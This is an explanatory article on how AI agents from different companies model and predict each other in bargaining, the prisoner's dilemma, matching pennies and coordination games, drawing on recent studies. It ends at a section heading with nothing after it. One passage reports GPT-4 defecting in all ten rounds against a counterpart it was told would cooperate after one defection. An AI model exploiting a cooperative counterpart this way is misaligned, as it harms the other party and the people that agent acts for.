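# How far AI agents from different developers can predict each other, and what depends on it

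## Policies, games and what it means to predict another agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person or a firm with little supervision. Some of those tasks involve other agents, such as negotiating a price or dividing up a job. When two agents come from different companies, neither can see the other's model, instructions or code, so each must rely on the other's messages and moves. Economists and computer scientists have begun to test how much an agent gains by predicting its counterpart under these conditions, and whether both agents benefit or one gains what the other loses. They take most of their terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses.

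Suppose a buyer's agent running on one company's model bargains over a used laptop with a seller's agent running on another's. The buyer's agent has instructions to pay at most $1,200, and the seller's to accept no less than $900. Neither knows the other's limit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample negotiation with these limits. The seller opens at $1,400. The buyer objects that this is too much for a used laptop and offers $950. The seller comes down to $1,150, the buyer goes up to $1,050, and the seller accepts. Each side does $150 better than its limit.

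Both agents could read the laptop's description, its past prices and every offer and message exchanged. Each also reasoned in private before it acted, and the other did not see that reasoning. Commercial agents work under similar conditions. The technical publisher O'Reilly describes "opaque execution" as a cornerstone of Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents exchange messages. Under this principle, an agent may choose to reveal its reasoning, memory or tools but does not have to.

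Knowing an agent's limit is not enough to predict what it will do. If the buyer had known about the seller's $900 limit, it might have held out for $920 and kept $280 of the $300 between the two limits. But the seller might also have walked away from $920, because it had instructions to refuse steep discounts, and then both would have earned nothing.

### Agents and their policies

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, made up of the instructions, tools and control code around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts memory, web browsers and computer interfaces among the tools. The scaffold also shapes how the model reasons and plans. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises the assumption that one can infer an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers, calling it unsubstantiated. A buyer's agent that learned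 which model the seller's agent runs on would therefore still need more information to predict how that agent behaves.

Researchers can vary an agent's model separately from the prompts and code around it. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses records of 13 models from six providers that played under identical prompts, so only the model differs. It also uses 91 agents from a student competition, which all ran on two closely related Google models but differ in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules.

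An agent's policy is the rule that the model and scaffold together follow to map everything the agent has seen so far to what it does next. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this input includes the public history, the agent's private information and its current beliefs about the other side. The rule can be random, so Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, write behaviour as P(a | H), the probability that the agent takes action a after history H. Language models usually behave somewhat randomly, since the same prompt can produce different replies.

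A counterpart model is an agent's estimate of the other side's policy, beliefs or preferences. (It has nothing to do with the language model that the other side runs on.) Its main use is to help the agent find a best response, the policy that earns most against a given counterpart policy. Write U(π, σ) for what policy π earns on average against counterpart policy σ. If an agent would play π₀ in ignorance, then knowing σ is worth

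max over π of U(π, σ) − U(π₀, σ)

to it. When each of two policies is a best response to the other, the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, and neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

Which agents an experiment pairs matters more for this subject than for most. In self-play, copies of the same agent face each other, and each can predict the other fairly well by working out what it would do in the other's place. In cross-play, the agents were built or generated independently, so this shortcut fails. Bergemann and colleagues had five models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI play buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, which gives 25 pairings. Five of those are self-play and four more match two different models from one developer, so 16 pair agents from different companies. All the models worked from the same prompt template, which real counterparts would not share.

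In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, but only 16 of them, mostly cheaper ones, played each other. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies written in advance. His results for those nine show how they treat a simple program, so we can only guess how they would treat each other.

### Moves, policies and preferences

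At a minimum, an agent can try to predict another agent's next move. Shapira and colleagues divide this into two tasks for a bargaining agent, which are predicting whether the counterpart will accept the current offer and, if it refuses, what it will propose instead. Such a forecast helps with the decision at hand. But a buyer choosing between offering $950 and $1,000 needs to compare the likely responses to both, and a forecast for one offer does not by itself show what would have happened after the other.

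The buyer needs at least part of the counterpart's policy for that. Albrecht and Stone describe two main ways to estimate a policy. The first uses observed moves. The simplest version counts how often the counterpart has made each move, and better versions keep separate counts for different situations. But there can be a great many situations. If behaviour depends on the last n observations and each can take m values, there are up to mⁿ cases to estimate. Even a ten-round game in which two players each choose between two moves has 349,525 possible histories after which a policy must specify a choice, and playing the game once covers only ten of them.

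The second way starts from a short list of types the counterpart might belong to, and shifts belief towards whichever type best fits the counterpart's moves. This can work after very few observations, but it can go badly wrong if the true type is missing from the list. Albrecht and Stone point out that the beliefs can't reveal this problem, because they only rank the listed types against each other.

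An agent may instead try to infer the preferences behind the policy, such as the seller's $900. Knowing these preferences helps it predict what the counterpart would do in situations that nobody has yet observed. The inference assumes that the counterpart pursues its preferences competently. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, that assumption nearly held in the most basic respect, since sellers rarely agreed to a price below their own limit when no price could suit both sides. Sellers running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 2.3% of these negotiations, the highest rate of the five models, and sellers running on OpenAI's o3 never did.

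Even a competent seller can be hard to predict, because two sellers with the same limit may differ in patience and temper. Zhang and colleagues give their simulated counterpart a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. They score the tested agent on how accurately it estimates all three and, separately, on how much money it makes, so they can check whether an agent that reads its counterpart well also bargains well. However, the counterpart is a fixed program, not another company's agent.

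### Four kinds of game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the version Affonso used, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so predicting the other's move doesn't help a player choose in a single round. Yet both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Repeating the game changes the problem because a player can then reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

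In pure coordination, the players have no conflict of interest, so each wants to be predictable. For example, two agents that share a programming job have to write dates in the same format, and any of several formats would do. Both succeed if they match, and both fail if they do not. With k equally good options and nothing to single one out, agents that pick at random match once in k attempts on average. Adopting one option as a convention solves the problem, but only if both agents adopt the same one.

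In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. An agent that guesses its counterpart's coin correctly with probability q gains 2q − 1 points a round on average, so even 60% accuracy gains it 0.2. A player can defend against prediction by choosing heads or tails at random with equal odds. An opponent then only breaks even on average, however good its predictions are, but the randomising player also gives up any chance of exploiting a predictable opponent.

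Bargaining with private reservation values, as in the laptop case, mixes common interest with conflict. A reservation value is the most a buyer will pay, b, or the least a seller will accept, s. At price p the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s, for a total of b − s. If b is above s, any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, but each dollar added to the price moves a dollar of gain from the buyer to the seller. If b is below s, the right result is no deal. The agents do not know at the start which situation they are in. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that under such two-sided uncertainty, no voluntary trading procedure that runs without outside subsidy can, in general, secure every worthwhile trade, so some negotiations fail even though neither agent has made a mistake.

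Experimenters can also give one agent more private information than the other. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a 2026 study of bargaining agents' honesty and credulity, some prompts tell one agent its counterpart's exact limit but give the counterpart only a range of possible values. With other prompts, both agents learn the exact limits, or neither does.

### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The value of a good prediction depends on the counterpart, as a small calculation shows. Tit-for-tat is a policy that needs no prediction, because it cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. The calculation compares the score of an agent that plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds with the highest score any policy could reach against the same counterpart. It uses Affonso's payoffs, and both sides know that the tenth round is the last.

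| Counterpart's policy | Tit-for-tat earns | Best response earns | Value of knowing | Counterpart's own score, against tit-for-tat and against the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 32 | 2 | 30, then 27 |
| Always defect | 9 | 10 | 1 | 14, then 10 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 20 | 30, then 0 |

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 30 each. An agent that knew it faced tit-for-tat would cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate, earning 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Defecting earlier would earn less, because the agent would then have to either accept a 0 to restore cooperation or settle for 1 a round. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, one point less than it would have earned by defecting from the start. Against an unconditional cooperator,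 tit-for-tat earns 30, while constant defection would earn 50.

The large gain therefore comes entirely out of the payoff of a counterpart that never retaliates against defection. The better-informed agent lowers the joint total in all three cases, from 60 to 59, from 23 to 20 and from 60 to 50.

These values also depend on what the agent would have done without knowing its counterpart's policy. An agent that always defects is already making the best response to two of the three counterparts, so the knowledge gains it nothing against them. Against tit-for-tat, the only counterpart that responds to the agent's moves, always defecting earns 14 points, and the knowledge would add 18.

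Correct forecasts of the next move may provide none of this. An agent that cooperates in every round sees ten cooperative moves whether it faces tit-for-tat or an unconditional cooperator. It could predict every move correctly and still not know whether it had passed up 2 points or 20. To tell the two apart, it has to defect. Suppose it defects in round one. If the counterpart also defected, it keeps defecting. Otherwise, it cooperates in round two, sees how the counterpart responds to the first defection, and plays the best response from round three on. This earns 31 points against tit-for-tat, 10 against the constant defector and 48 against the unconditional cooperator, each within 2 points of the maximum.

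The test loses little only because the list of possible policies is complete. Suppose the opponent is playing a policy missing from the list, grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. In the first two rounds it behaves like tit-for-tat, so the testing agent mistakes it for tit-for-tat and tries unsuccessfully to restore cooperation. The testing agent ends with at most 12 points, whereas it would have earned 30 by playing plain tit-for-tat.

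If both sides predict each other, and both are rational and certain that the other is, they will never cooperate when they know which round is last. The argument for this is called backward induction. Both will defect in round ten, because no round follows it. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they will defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first round. Each earns 10, whereas two tit-for-tat players, who predict nothing, earn 30 each.

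The argument requires a great deal of certainty, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that cooperating can be rational for a player who slightly suspects that the other might not always defect, or who believes that the other suspects the same of them. In long games of known length, people mostly behave as they do in games without a fixed end, until the last few rounds. In Affonso's ten-round version, where the prompt states the number of rounds, language models range from defecting almost constantly to cooperating in most rounds.

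## The view that success depends on modelling the counterpart

In the ten-round example, no single policy is best against every counterpart, so an agent has reason to model the one it faces. Even if a skilled agent knows the best response to every policy, it has to find out which policy its counterpart is using. Until then, it must use a policy that does tolerably against many counterparts but is best against few.

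The argument applies to partners as well as opponents, because even very capable agents fail to coordinate if they pick different conventions. Albrecht and Stone call modelling the other agents "a key requirement for effective collaboration" when there is no protocol for coordinating or communicating.

Research on opponent modelling developed around games such as chess. The standard program used minimax, choosing each move as if the opponent would make the strongest possible reply. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers recognised that a program could do better than minimax against a weaker player if it knew that player's limitations. Ad hoc teamwork, the study of agents that join a team without having trained with it, extends the idea to cooperation. Albrecht and Stone describe an agent that performed well in a grid-based pursuit game even when its list of known behaviours lacked its teammates'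 actual behaviours, as long as the list included similar ones.

Other researchers study theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment, SymmToM, in which agents that modelled the others' mental states beat agents that did not, but did worse than agents that were given the true mental states. This suggests that even a partial model of the counterpart helps, and that a better one would help more.

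### The value of a forecast in matching pennies

Matching pennies shows exactly how much an agent can gain by predicting its opponent. Suppose the agent wins a point when the coins match and loses one when they don't, and its opponent plays heads with probability p in every round. Always playing heads earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points per round, and always playing tails earns 1 − 2p, so the best response earns |2p − 1|. Equilibrium play, which picks heads or tails with equal probability, earns an average of 0 whatever p is. If p = 0.7, predicting the opponent gains the agent an average of 0.4 points per round, or 20 points over fifty rounds.

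The agent does not need to know p precisely. Any estimate above one half leads it to play heads, so an estimate of 0.55 earns as much as the true 0.7. The simplest way to estimate p is to count how often each side has come up, a method that game theorists have called fictitious play since 1951. If p is 0.7, the probability that heads will be the more frequent side is about 84% after five rounds and 95% after fifteen. A smaller bias takes longer to detect, but the agent also gains less from detecting it.

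However, an agent that always plays heads is perfectly predictable, so an opponent that notices can switch to tails and win every round. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that limit this danger by preparing for the worst opponent policy within some distance of the estimate. If the agent estimates that the opponent plays heads with probability 0.7 and allows a margin of 0.1, the worst case is 0.6, so the agent still plays heads and expects at least 0.2 a round. With a margin of 0.25, the opponent might favour either side, so the agent goes back to randomising, which is safer but gives up the profit it would make if its estimate were right.

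### Inferring a counterpart's type

Counting is enough for an opponent that ignores the past. Against one that reacts to earlier moves, an agent can start from a list of types instead. Each type is a complete policy, which a human expert can write or the agent can learn from earlier counterparts. The agent gives each type a prior probability and then updates it after every move by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a type = old belief × probability of the move under that type ÷ probability of the move averaged over all types

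Take two invented types for the prisoner's dilemma. After the agent cooperates, a reciprocator cooperates with probability 0.90 and an exploiter with probability 0.02. The agent thinks them equally likely, cooperates, and then sees the counterpart cooperate. Its belief in the reciprocator rises from 0.50 to

(0.50 × 0.90) ÷ (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.02) = 0.45 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.98

A single move nearly settles which type the counterpart is, because the move is 45 times as likely under one type as under the other. An agent that had given the first type a probability of only 0.10 would raise it to 0.83 after seeing the move.

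In the last step, the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected payoff, weighting each type of counterpart by its updated probability. Suppose five rounds remain, both types always defect after the agent defects, and the payoffs are the same as in the ten-round example (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). The table compares two simple plans for these rounds.

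| Counterpart's move after the agent cooperated | Belief in the reciprocator | Expected points if the agent keeps cooperating | Expected points if it defects from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen | 0.50 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Cooperated | 0.98 | 13.2 | 8.5 |
| Defected | 0.09 | 1.5 | 5.4 |

Before the observation the two plans are almost equally good. Afterwards, the wrong one costs about 4 or 5 points.

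Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this kind of learning can work for both sides at once. If neither player's beliefs rule out anything that can actually happen, their forecasts of future play become arbitrarily accurate and their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) extends the argument to language-model agents that update their beliefs and learn to best-respond, and tests them in self-play on five repeated games. It also concludes that agents that forecast only the next move should generally fail to sustain cooperation. Reaching an equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation either, since two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

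### Where type inference breaks down

Suppose the counterpart decides each move by tossing a coin, and the agent's list of types doesn't include this one. Over ten rounds in which the agent cooperates, the counterpart cooperates five times and defects five times. Each cooperation multiplies the odds in favour of the reciprocator by 45, and each defection divides them by only 9.8. The agent ends up 99.95% sure that it faces a reciprocator, although a reciprocator would cooperate five times or fewer in only about one in 600 such runs. The agent keeps cooperating and earns an average of 1.5 points a round, whereas defecting would earn 3.

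Albrecht and Stone address this by testing the favoured type against the record, as a statistician would test a hypothesis. If its predictions fit too badly, the agent can drop it and fall back on a cautious default such as minimax. The test can show that the model is wrong, but it does not help the agent find a better one.

A counterpart that changes causes a different problem, because old evidence keeps its full weight. After ten cooperative moves, it would take 17 defections in a row to bring the agent's belief that the counterpart is the reciprocator back below one half, and the agent would have to keep cooperating throughout. Agents from other companies may well change, since they can learn during a negotiation and their developers can replace the model between negotiations. Giving recent moves more weight speeds up the correction but leaves less evidence for each estimate. Albrecht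 and Stone listed changing behaviour among the field's open problems.

The agent's own moves can also create the evidence that misleads it. In Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a small open model from DeepSeek played 250 thirty-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against five fixed programs. Against the program that always cooperated, reasoning raised the model's rate of correct identification from 2% to 88% and its probability of choosing the best action from 27% to 83%. Against tit-for-tat, reasoning left identification at about 50% and cut the probability of the best action from 71% to 35%. Once the model had defected, tit-for-tat defected in return, and the resulting mutual defection looked like play against a constant defector. The model then defected again, so it did not see that tit-for-tat would have returned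 cooperation.

Against a program that moved at random, the same model identified its counterpart's type correctly only 26% of the time but had an 87% probability of choosing the best action. Defection is the best response to a random player, and the model also defected by default when unsure. So an agent can succeed without modelling its counterpart well if its default action happens to work well against that counterpart.

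### When the counterpart models back

The hardest case for the view is a counterpart that also makes forecasts. In matching pennies, suppose that the player who wants the coins to differ starts out inclined to play heads. A matching player that expects this plays heads. An opponent that expects that plays tails, a matching player one step deeper also plays tails, and an opponent one step deeper than that plays heads again. Game theorists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. More steps do not always help, since a matching player that reasons five steps deep plays heads and loses to an opponent that reasons two steps deep and plays tails.

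Recursive methods stop the regress at a chosen depth and assume something simple there, for example that the other side moves at random. Each agent then assumes that it reasons more deeply than its counterpart, which cannot be true of both. In practice the useful depth may be small. Albrecht and Stone cite an analysis of human play in which people reasoned 1.5 steps deep on average. They also cite experiments with artificial agents in rock-paper-scissors and negotiation, where going beyond two steps brought no significant benefit.

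If both players in matching pennies forecast correctly and respond optimally, the only stable outcome is for each to choose heads or tails with equal probability. At p = 0.5 the value |2p − 1| is zero, so in pure conflict two equally good forecasters gain nothing from their skill. Agents with a common interest can also fail to coordinate. If two agents have chosen different date formats, and each expects the other to keep its format, both will switch and the formats still won't match.

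### Asking a language model to predict first

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that language models benefit from making a forecast. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta played 144 kinds of two-player, two-choice games against each other and against themselves, for ten rounds each. The models were GPT-4, two of its predecessors, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. All five are old, and GPT-4, the strongest, came out in March 2023. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest and worse in several kinds that require coordination.

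In the coordination game Battle of the Sexes, two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. The first option gives one player 10 points and the other 7, and the second option reverses those scores. People often solve the game by taking turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched only half the time and GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round. Both sides would have averaged 8.5 if GPT-4 had followed the alternation.

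GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 on, or from round 3 on if it observed the game instead of playing. They then told it to predict the program's move before choosing its own, and it began alternating in round 5.

The same prompt helped in games with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play ten rounds each of Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma, either against ordinary GPT-4 or against GPT-4 with the prediction step. In Battle of the Sexes, the prediction step improved coordination and raised participants' scores (standardised effect 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but scores did not detectably change.

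Some of the gain from the prediction step could come from reasoning of any kind, because ordinary GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, roughly one word, while the prompted version could reason first. Many newer models reason by default. A forecast also doesn't always help both sides. When the researchers told GPT-4 that its counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. Under the study's payoffs, that earns GPT-4 95 points and the counterpart 5.

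Newer models seem better at acting on what they predict, at least in simple games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with the best responses to its stated beliefs. Choosing the best response would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials with two actions but in 28.1% of trials with three, and real negotiations offer far more than three possible moves.

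Xie and colleagues tested a prediction step on newer models in a hide-and-seek game with the payoffs of matching pennies, where the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. The opponent was a program that models how its counterpart learns. When asked to estimate the program's strategy and predict its move before choosing, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points per fifty-round match as hider (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1) and 1.7 as seeker, though the seeker gain could be chance. The older Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, lost about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider in the same format, against a simpler program that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss. Differences in the prompts make the Qwen result less certain, but acting on a poor forecast can lower a model's score.

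In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues tested separately how much a good counterpart model helps and how hard it is to build one. For 54 decisions from recorded matches, they gave GPT-5.4 the program's actual belief about what its counterpart would do next. GPT-5.4 then chose the best action in 96.3% of the decisions, up from 66.7%. It chose worse with shuffled beliefs than with its own estimates, so the benefit depended on the beliefs being correct. In a separate set of matches, GPT-5.4 had to estimate the program's belief from past moves, and its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of one half.

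## The view that general skill and shared conventions are enough

If even GPT-5.4 estimates its opponent's beliefs this poorly, an agent's model of its counterpart may be inaccurate. The rival view is that an agent often doesn't need such a model. A skilled agent can choose a policy that does reasonably well against almost anyone, and two agents that need to match each other can both apply a principle that each would reach independently. How well this works depends on the kind of game.

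### A guarantee against any opponent

The case is strongest in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Write U(π, σ) again for what policy π earns on average against counterpart policy σ. A minimax policy π* satisfies

U(π*, σ) ≥ v for every σ, where v = max over π of (min over σ of U(π, σ))

The number v is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that when players can randomise, the opponent also has a policy that limits every policy π to v or less, so no policy can guarantee more than v. In matching pennies v is 0, and picking heads or tails with equal probability guarantees it. The guarantee holds even against an opponent that knows the policy, as long as it can't see each choice in advance.

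A minimax policy gives up the extra points that a best response would earn, such as the 0.4 points a round available in matching pennies against an opponent that plays heads 70% of the time. But it does gain from some mistakes. Suppose the opponent can also pass, which gives the other player half a point. If it passes in one round out of five, the minimax player gains an average of 0.1 points a round, even without noticing the passes. The minimax player doesn't gain from habits like favouring heads, which lose the opponent points only if someone exploits them.

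Developers can look for such policies without data about future opponents by training a program against itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) credits this training with superhuman play in chess, Go and poker. Separate training does no harm in two-player zero-sum games, because all the optimal policies are interchangeable when the opponent also plays optimally, as *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) notes.

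Few dealings between companies' agents are zero-sum, though, and the guarantee is worth much less in those that aren't. In the laptop negotiation, the seller could refuse every offer, so the most a buyer can guarantee itself is a gain of zero, which it could also get by walking away at once. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that in pure coordination with n options, an agent can guarantee itself at most a 1/n chance of matching. An agent that wants a share of the joint gains has to take some risk on what the other side will do.

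### Rules that respond instead of predicting

Tit-for-tat does well in a game with joint gains without predicting the other player's moves. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics and readers of computer magazines to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat won both the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 63. Players in the second tournament did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect in the final round.

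Part of the explanation is that opponents can gain very little over tit-for-tat. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) proves that in any symmetric game with two choices per player, even an opponent that knows it faces tit-for-tat can finish ahead by at most the largest payoff gap of a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent takes a 5-point lead by defecting while tit-for-tat cooperates. Tit-for-tat then defects until the opponent cooperates, and the opponent loses the 5-point lead in the round when it does. In the ten-round example, both the constant defector and the best-informed opponent finished 5 points ahead.

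A strategy that finishes only slightly behind its opponent can still score far below the best response. In that example, tit-for-tat tied with the unconditional cooperator but scored 20 points less than the best response would have.

The theorem also fails in some games with more than two choices. In rock-paper-scissors, tit-for-tat copies its opponent's last move, so an opponent that knows this can win every round after the first by playing whatever beats its own last move. The theorem does not cover a buyer and a seller either, because their positions are not symmetric.

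Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code of all 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats and averaged 2.88 points a round, close to the 3 that constant mutual cooperation gives. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It mostly plays like tit-for-tat, but every 25 moves it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent looks random or hostile. Tit-for-tat's closest rival therefore used a crude model of its opponent, but against these entries the model didn't improve on the simpler rule.

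The other entries in the second tournament suited tit-for-tat. People knew it had won the first, so many designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it, and the programs cooperated in 75% of moves overall. When Knight and colleagues ran a much more varied tournament with 272 strategies, Borufsen's program did best of the original entries, in 16th place, so tit-for-tat finished lower. Most of the strategies that ranked above Borufsen's program came from automated training, and they seem to have gained by exploiting weak opponents. The differences were small, however, with the winner averaging 2.80 points a round and Borufsen's program 2.74.

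Errors do more damage. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting, lowering each player's average from 3 points a round to 2.5. A second accident can lock them into mutual defection at 1 point a round. Over a long enough match with occasional errors, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves, and each player averages 2.25 points. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten among the original 63 strategies. Language-model agents may well make such errors, for example by misreading a message or sampling an unusual reply.

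Tit-for-tat also may not show that prediction is unnecessary. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of repeated and evolutionary games, points out that opponents can easily identify tit-for-tat and predict what it will do, which is why cooperating is their best reply. If so, tit-for-tat needs no model of its opponent partly because the opponent can model it. An opponent that cannot tell that its defections cause the retaliation has no reason to stop defecting. One example is the DeepSeek model that kept defecting against tit-for-tat in Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube's experiment.

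### Focal points

Tit-for-tat needs repeated play, so it can't help two agents that meet once and have to make the same choice. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often solve this problem by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If both chose at random, they would match 1% of the time, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

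Ballestero and colleagues distinguish three ways an option can stand out. With primary salience, an answer comes to mind even without a reason to match. With secondary salience, a player chooses what it expects to come to the other's mind. With Schelling salience, the players look for a rule that singles out one option, even if few people would have thought of that option first. The researchers put 12 open-ended questions to 16 language models. When simply asked for a positive number, the models answered 1 in 5.8% of replies. When told they would be rewarded only for matching another language model, they answered 1 in 78.8%.

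Across all the questions, models with this incentive matched copies of themselves 72% of the time, while people matched other people 31% of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy, or "another person", changed its written reasoning about the partner but had little effect on the results. This would be expected if the models relied on general principles rather than on beliefs about the particular partner.

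Copies of the same model have an advantage, since the same things stand out to both. Pairs of different models agreed less often than copies did, but even without a reward for matching, they gave the same answer 36% of the time, compared with 14% for people. Different models therefore also have some common ground.

### Other-Play and the lever game

Focal points usually depend on labels, such as the names of cities or the sides of a coin. Hu and colleagues looked for a principle that works without labels. In their lever game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point and nothing distinguishes the levers, the best they can do is pull one at random, which scores 0.1 points on average.

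Now suppose one lever gives a reward of only 0.9. The other nine still look identical, so two strangers who choose among them match one time in nine on average, for an average reward of 1/9, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one both can identify, and if both pull it they get 0.9 every time. The same reasoning favours this lever at any reward above 1/9.

Self-play training misses this solution, because it looks for the pair of policies that earns most together:

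maximise U(π₁, π₂)

Two policies that train together can settle on, say, the fourth lever and earn 1 point. A separate training run may settle on the seventh, and agents from the two runs would then earn nothing when paired. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one self-play would never choose, because partners who have already agreed on a lever earn more with any of the others.

Other-Play changes the objective. It picks a random relabelling φ that leaves the game itself unchanged, applies it to the partner's policy, and maximises the average result:

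maximise the average over φ of U(π₁, φ(π₂))

In the lever game, two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. If both policies pull the fourth lever, which pays 1.0, randomly relabelling the levers makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the pair scores 1/9 on average. Relabelling cannot move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has that payoff, so a pair that pulls it scores 0.9. Hu and colleagues trained some agents with ordinary self-play and others with Other-Play, which applies this relabelling during training. The self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed with agents from other runs, while the Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both.

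The researchers then used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents trained with a standard self-play method averaged 24.0 with their training partner but only 2.5 with agents from other runs of the same method. Adding Other-Play raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.3. An extra training task that taught agents to recognise playable cards raised it to 17.7 without Other-Play and 22.1 with it. Twenty members of a board game club played one game with each of two bots, averaging 15.8 points with an Other-Play bot and 9.2 with a self-play bot.

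The artificial partners in these tests all came from one laboratory, and each comparison used partners trained by a single method. More recently, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reported that coding agents from different developers wrote policies that work well together, although some of those policies model the partner's responses.

### A model of the population

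An agent should pull the 0.9 lever only if the stranger will pull it too. Treutlein and colleagues observe that an agent whose partners all come from self-play should instead choose at random among the levers worth 1 point, since the 0.9 lever would earn it nothing. Other-Play therefore assumes that the stranger's developer also prepared it to work with strangers, with the same general approach in mind. The agent relies on a model of the population its partners come from instead of a model of the individual partner.

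That model can be very rough. Suppose a fraction r of possible partners pull the 0.9 lever and the rest choose at random among the other nine. The 0.9 lever then earns 0.9r on average, and any other lever earns (1 − r)/9. The two are equal when r is about 0.11, so an agent should pull the 0.9 lever if it thinks more than about one partner in nine will do so. This rough model lets the agent decide before it has seen its partner act, which is an advantage over a model that needs several rounds of evidence.

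A rough model is not always enough, because a principle can leave more than one option. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each pull one of two levers, earning 1 point for matching and losing 1 for differing. After each round, they see what the other pulled. If they match in the first round, both can repeat their choice in the second or both can switch. The two plans are equally good under Other-Play, and players who follow the same one earn an average of 0.5 points. If one repeats and the other switches, they average −0.5. Developers could agree on a way to break such ties, but that would be the kind of prior agreement that zero-shot coordination is supposed to do without. Choosing to repeat because it seems more natural also relies on an assumption about how the other side thinks.

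Two sensible principles can also conflict. Aharon and colleagues show that there may not be a single focal point when players differ in what stands out to them. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write policies for a game in which one lever has a payoff of 1.01 and another has a "big red arrow". Google's Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either principle would work if both agents followed it, but these two would choose different levers. To match, at least one would need to know something about the other.

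## The view that what matters is who can predict whom

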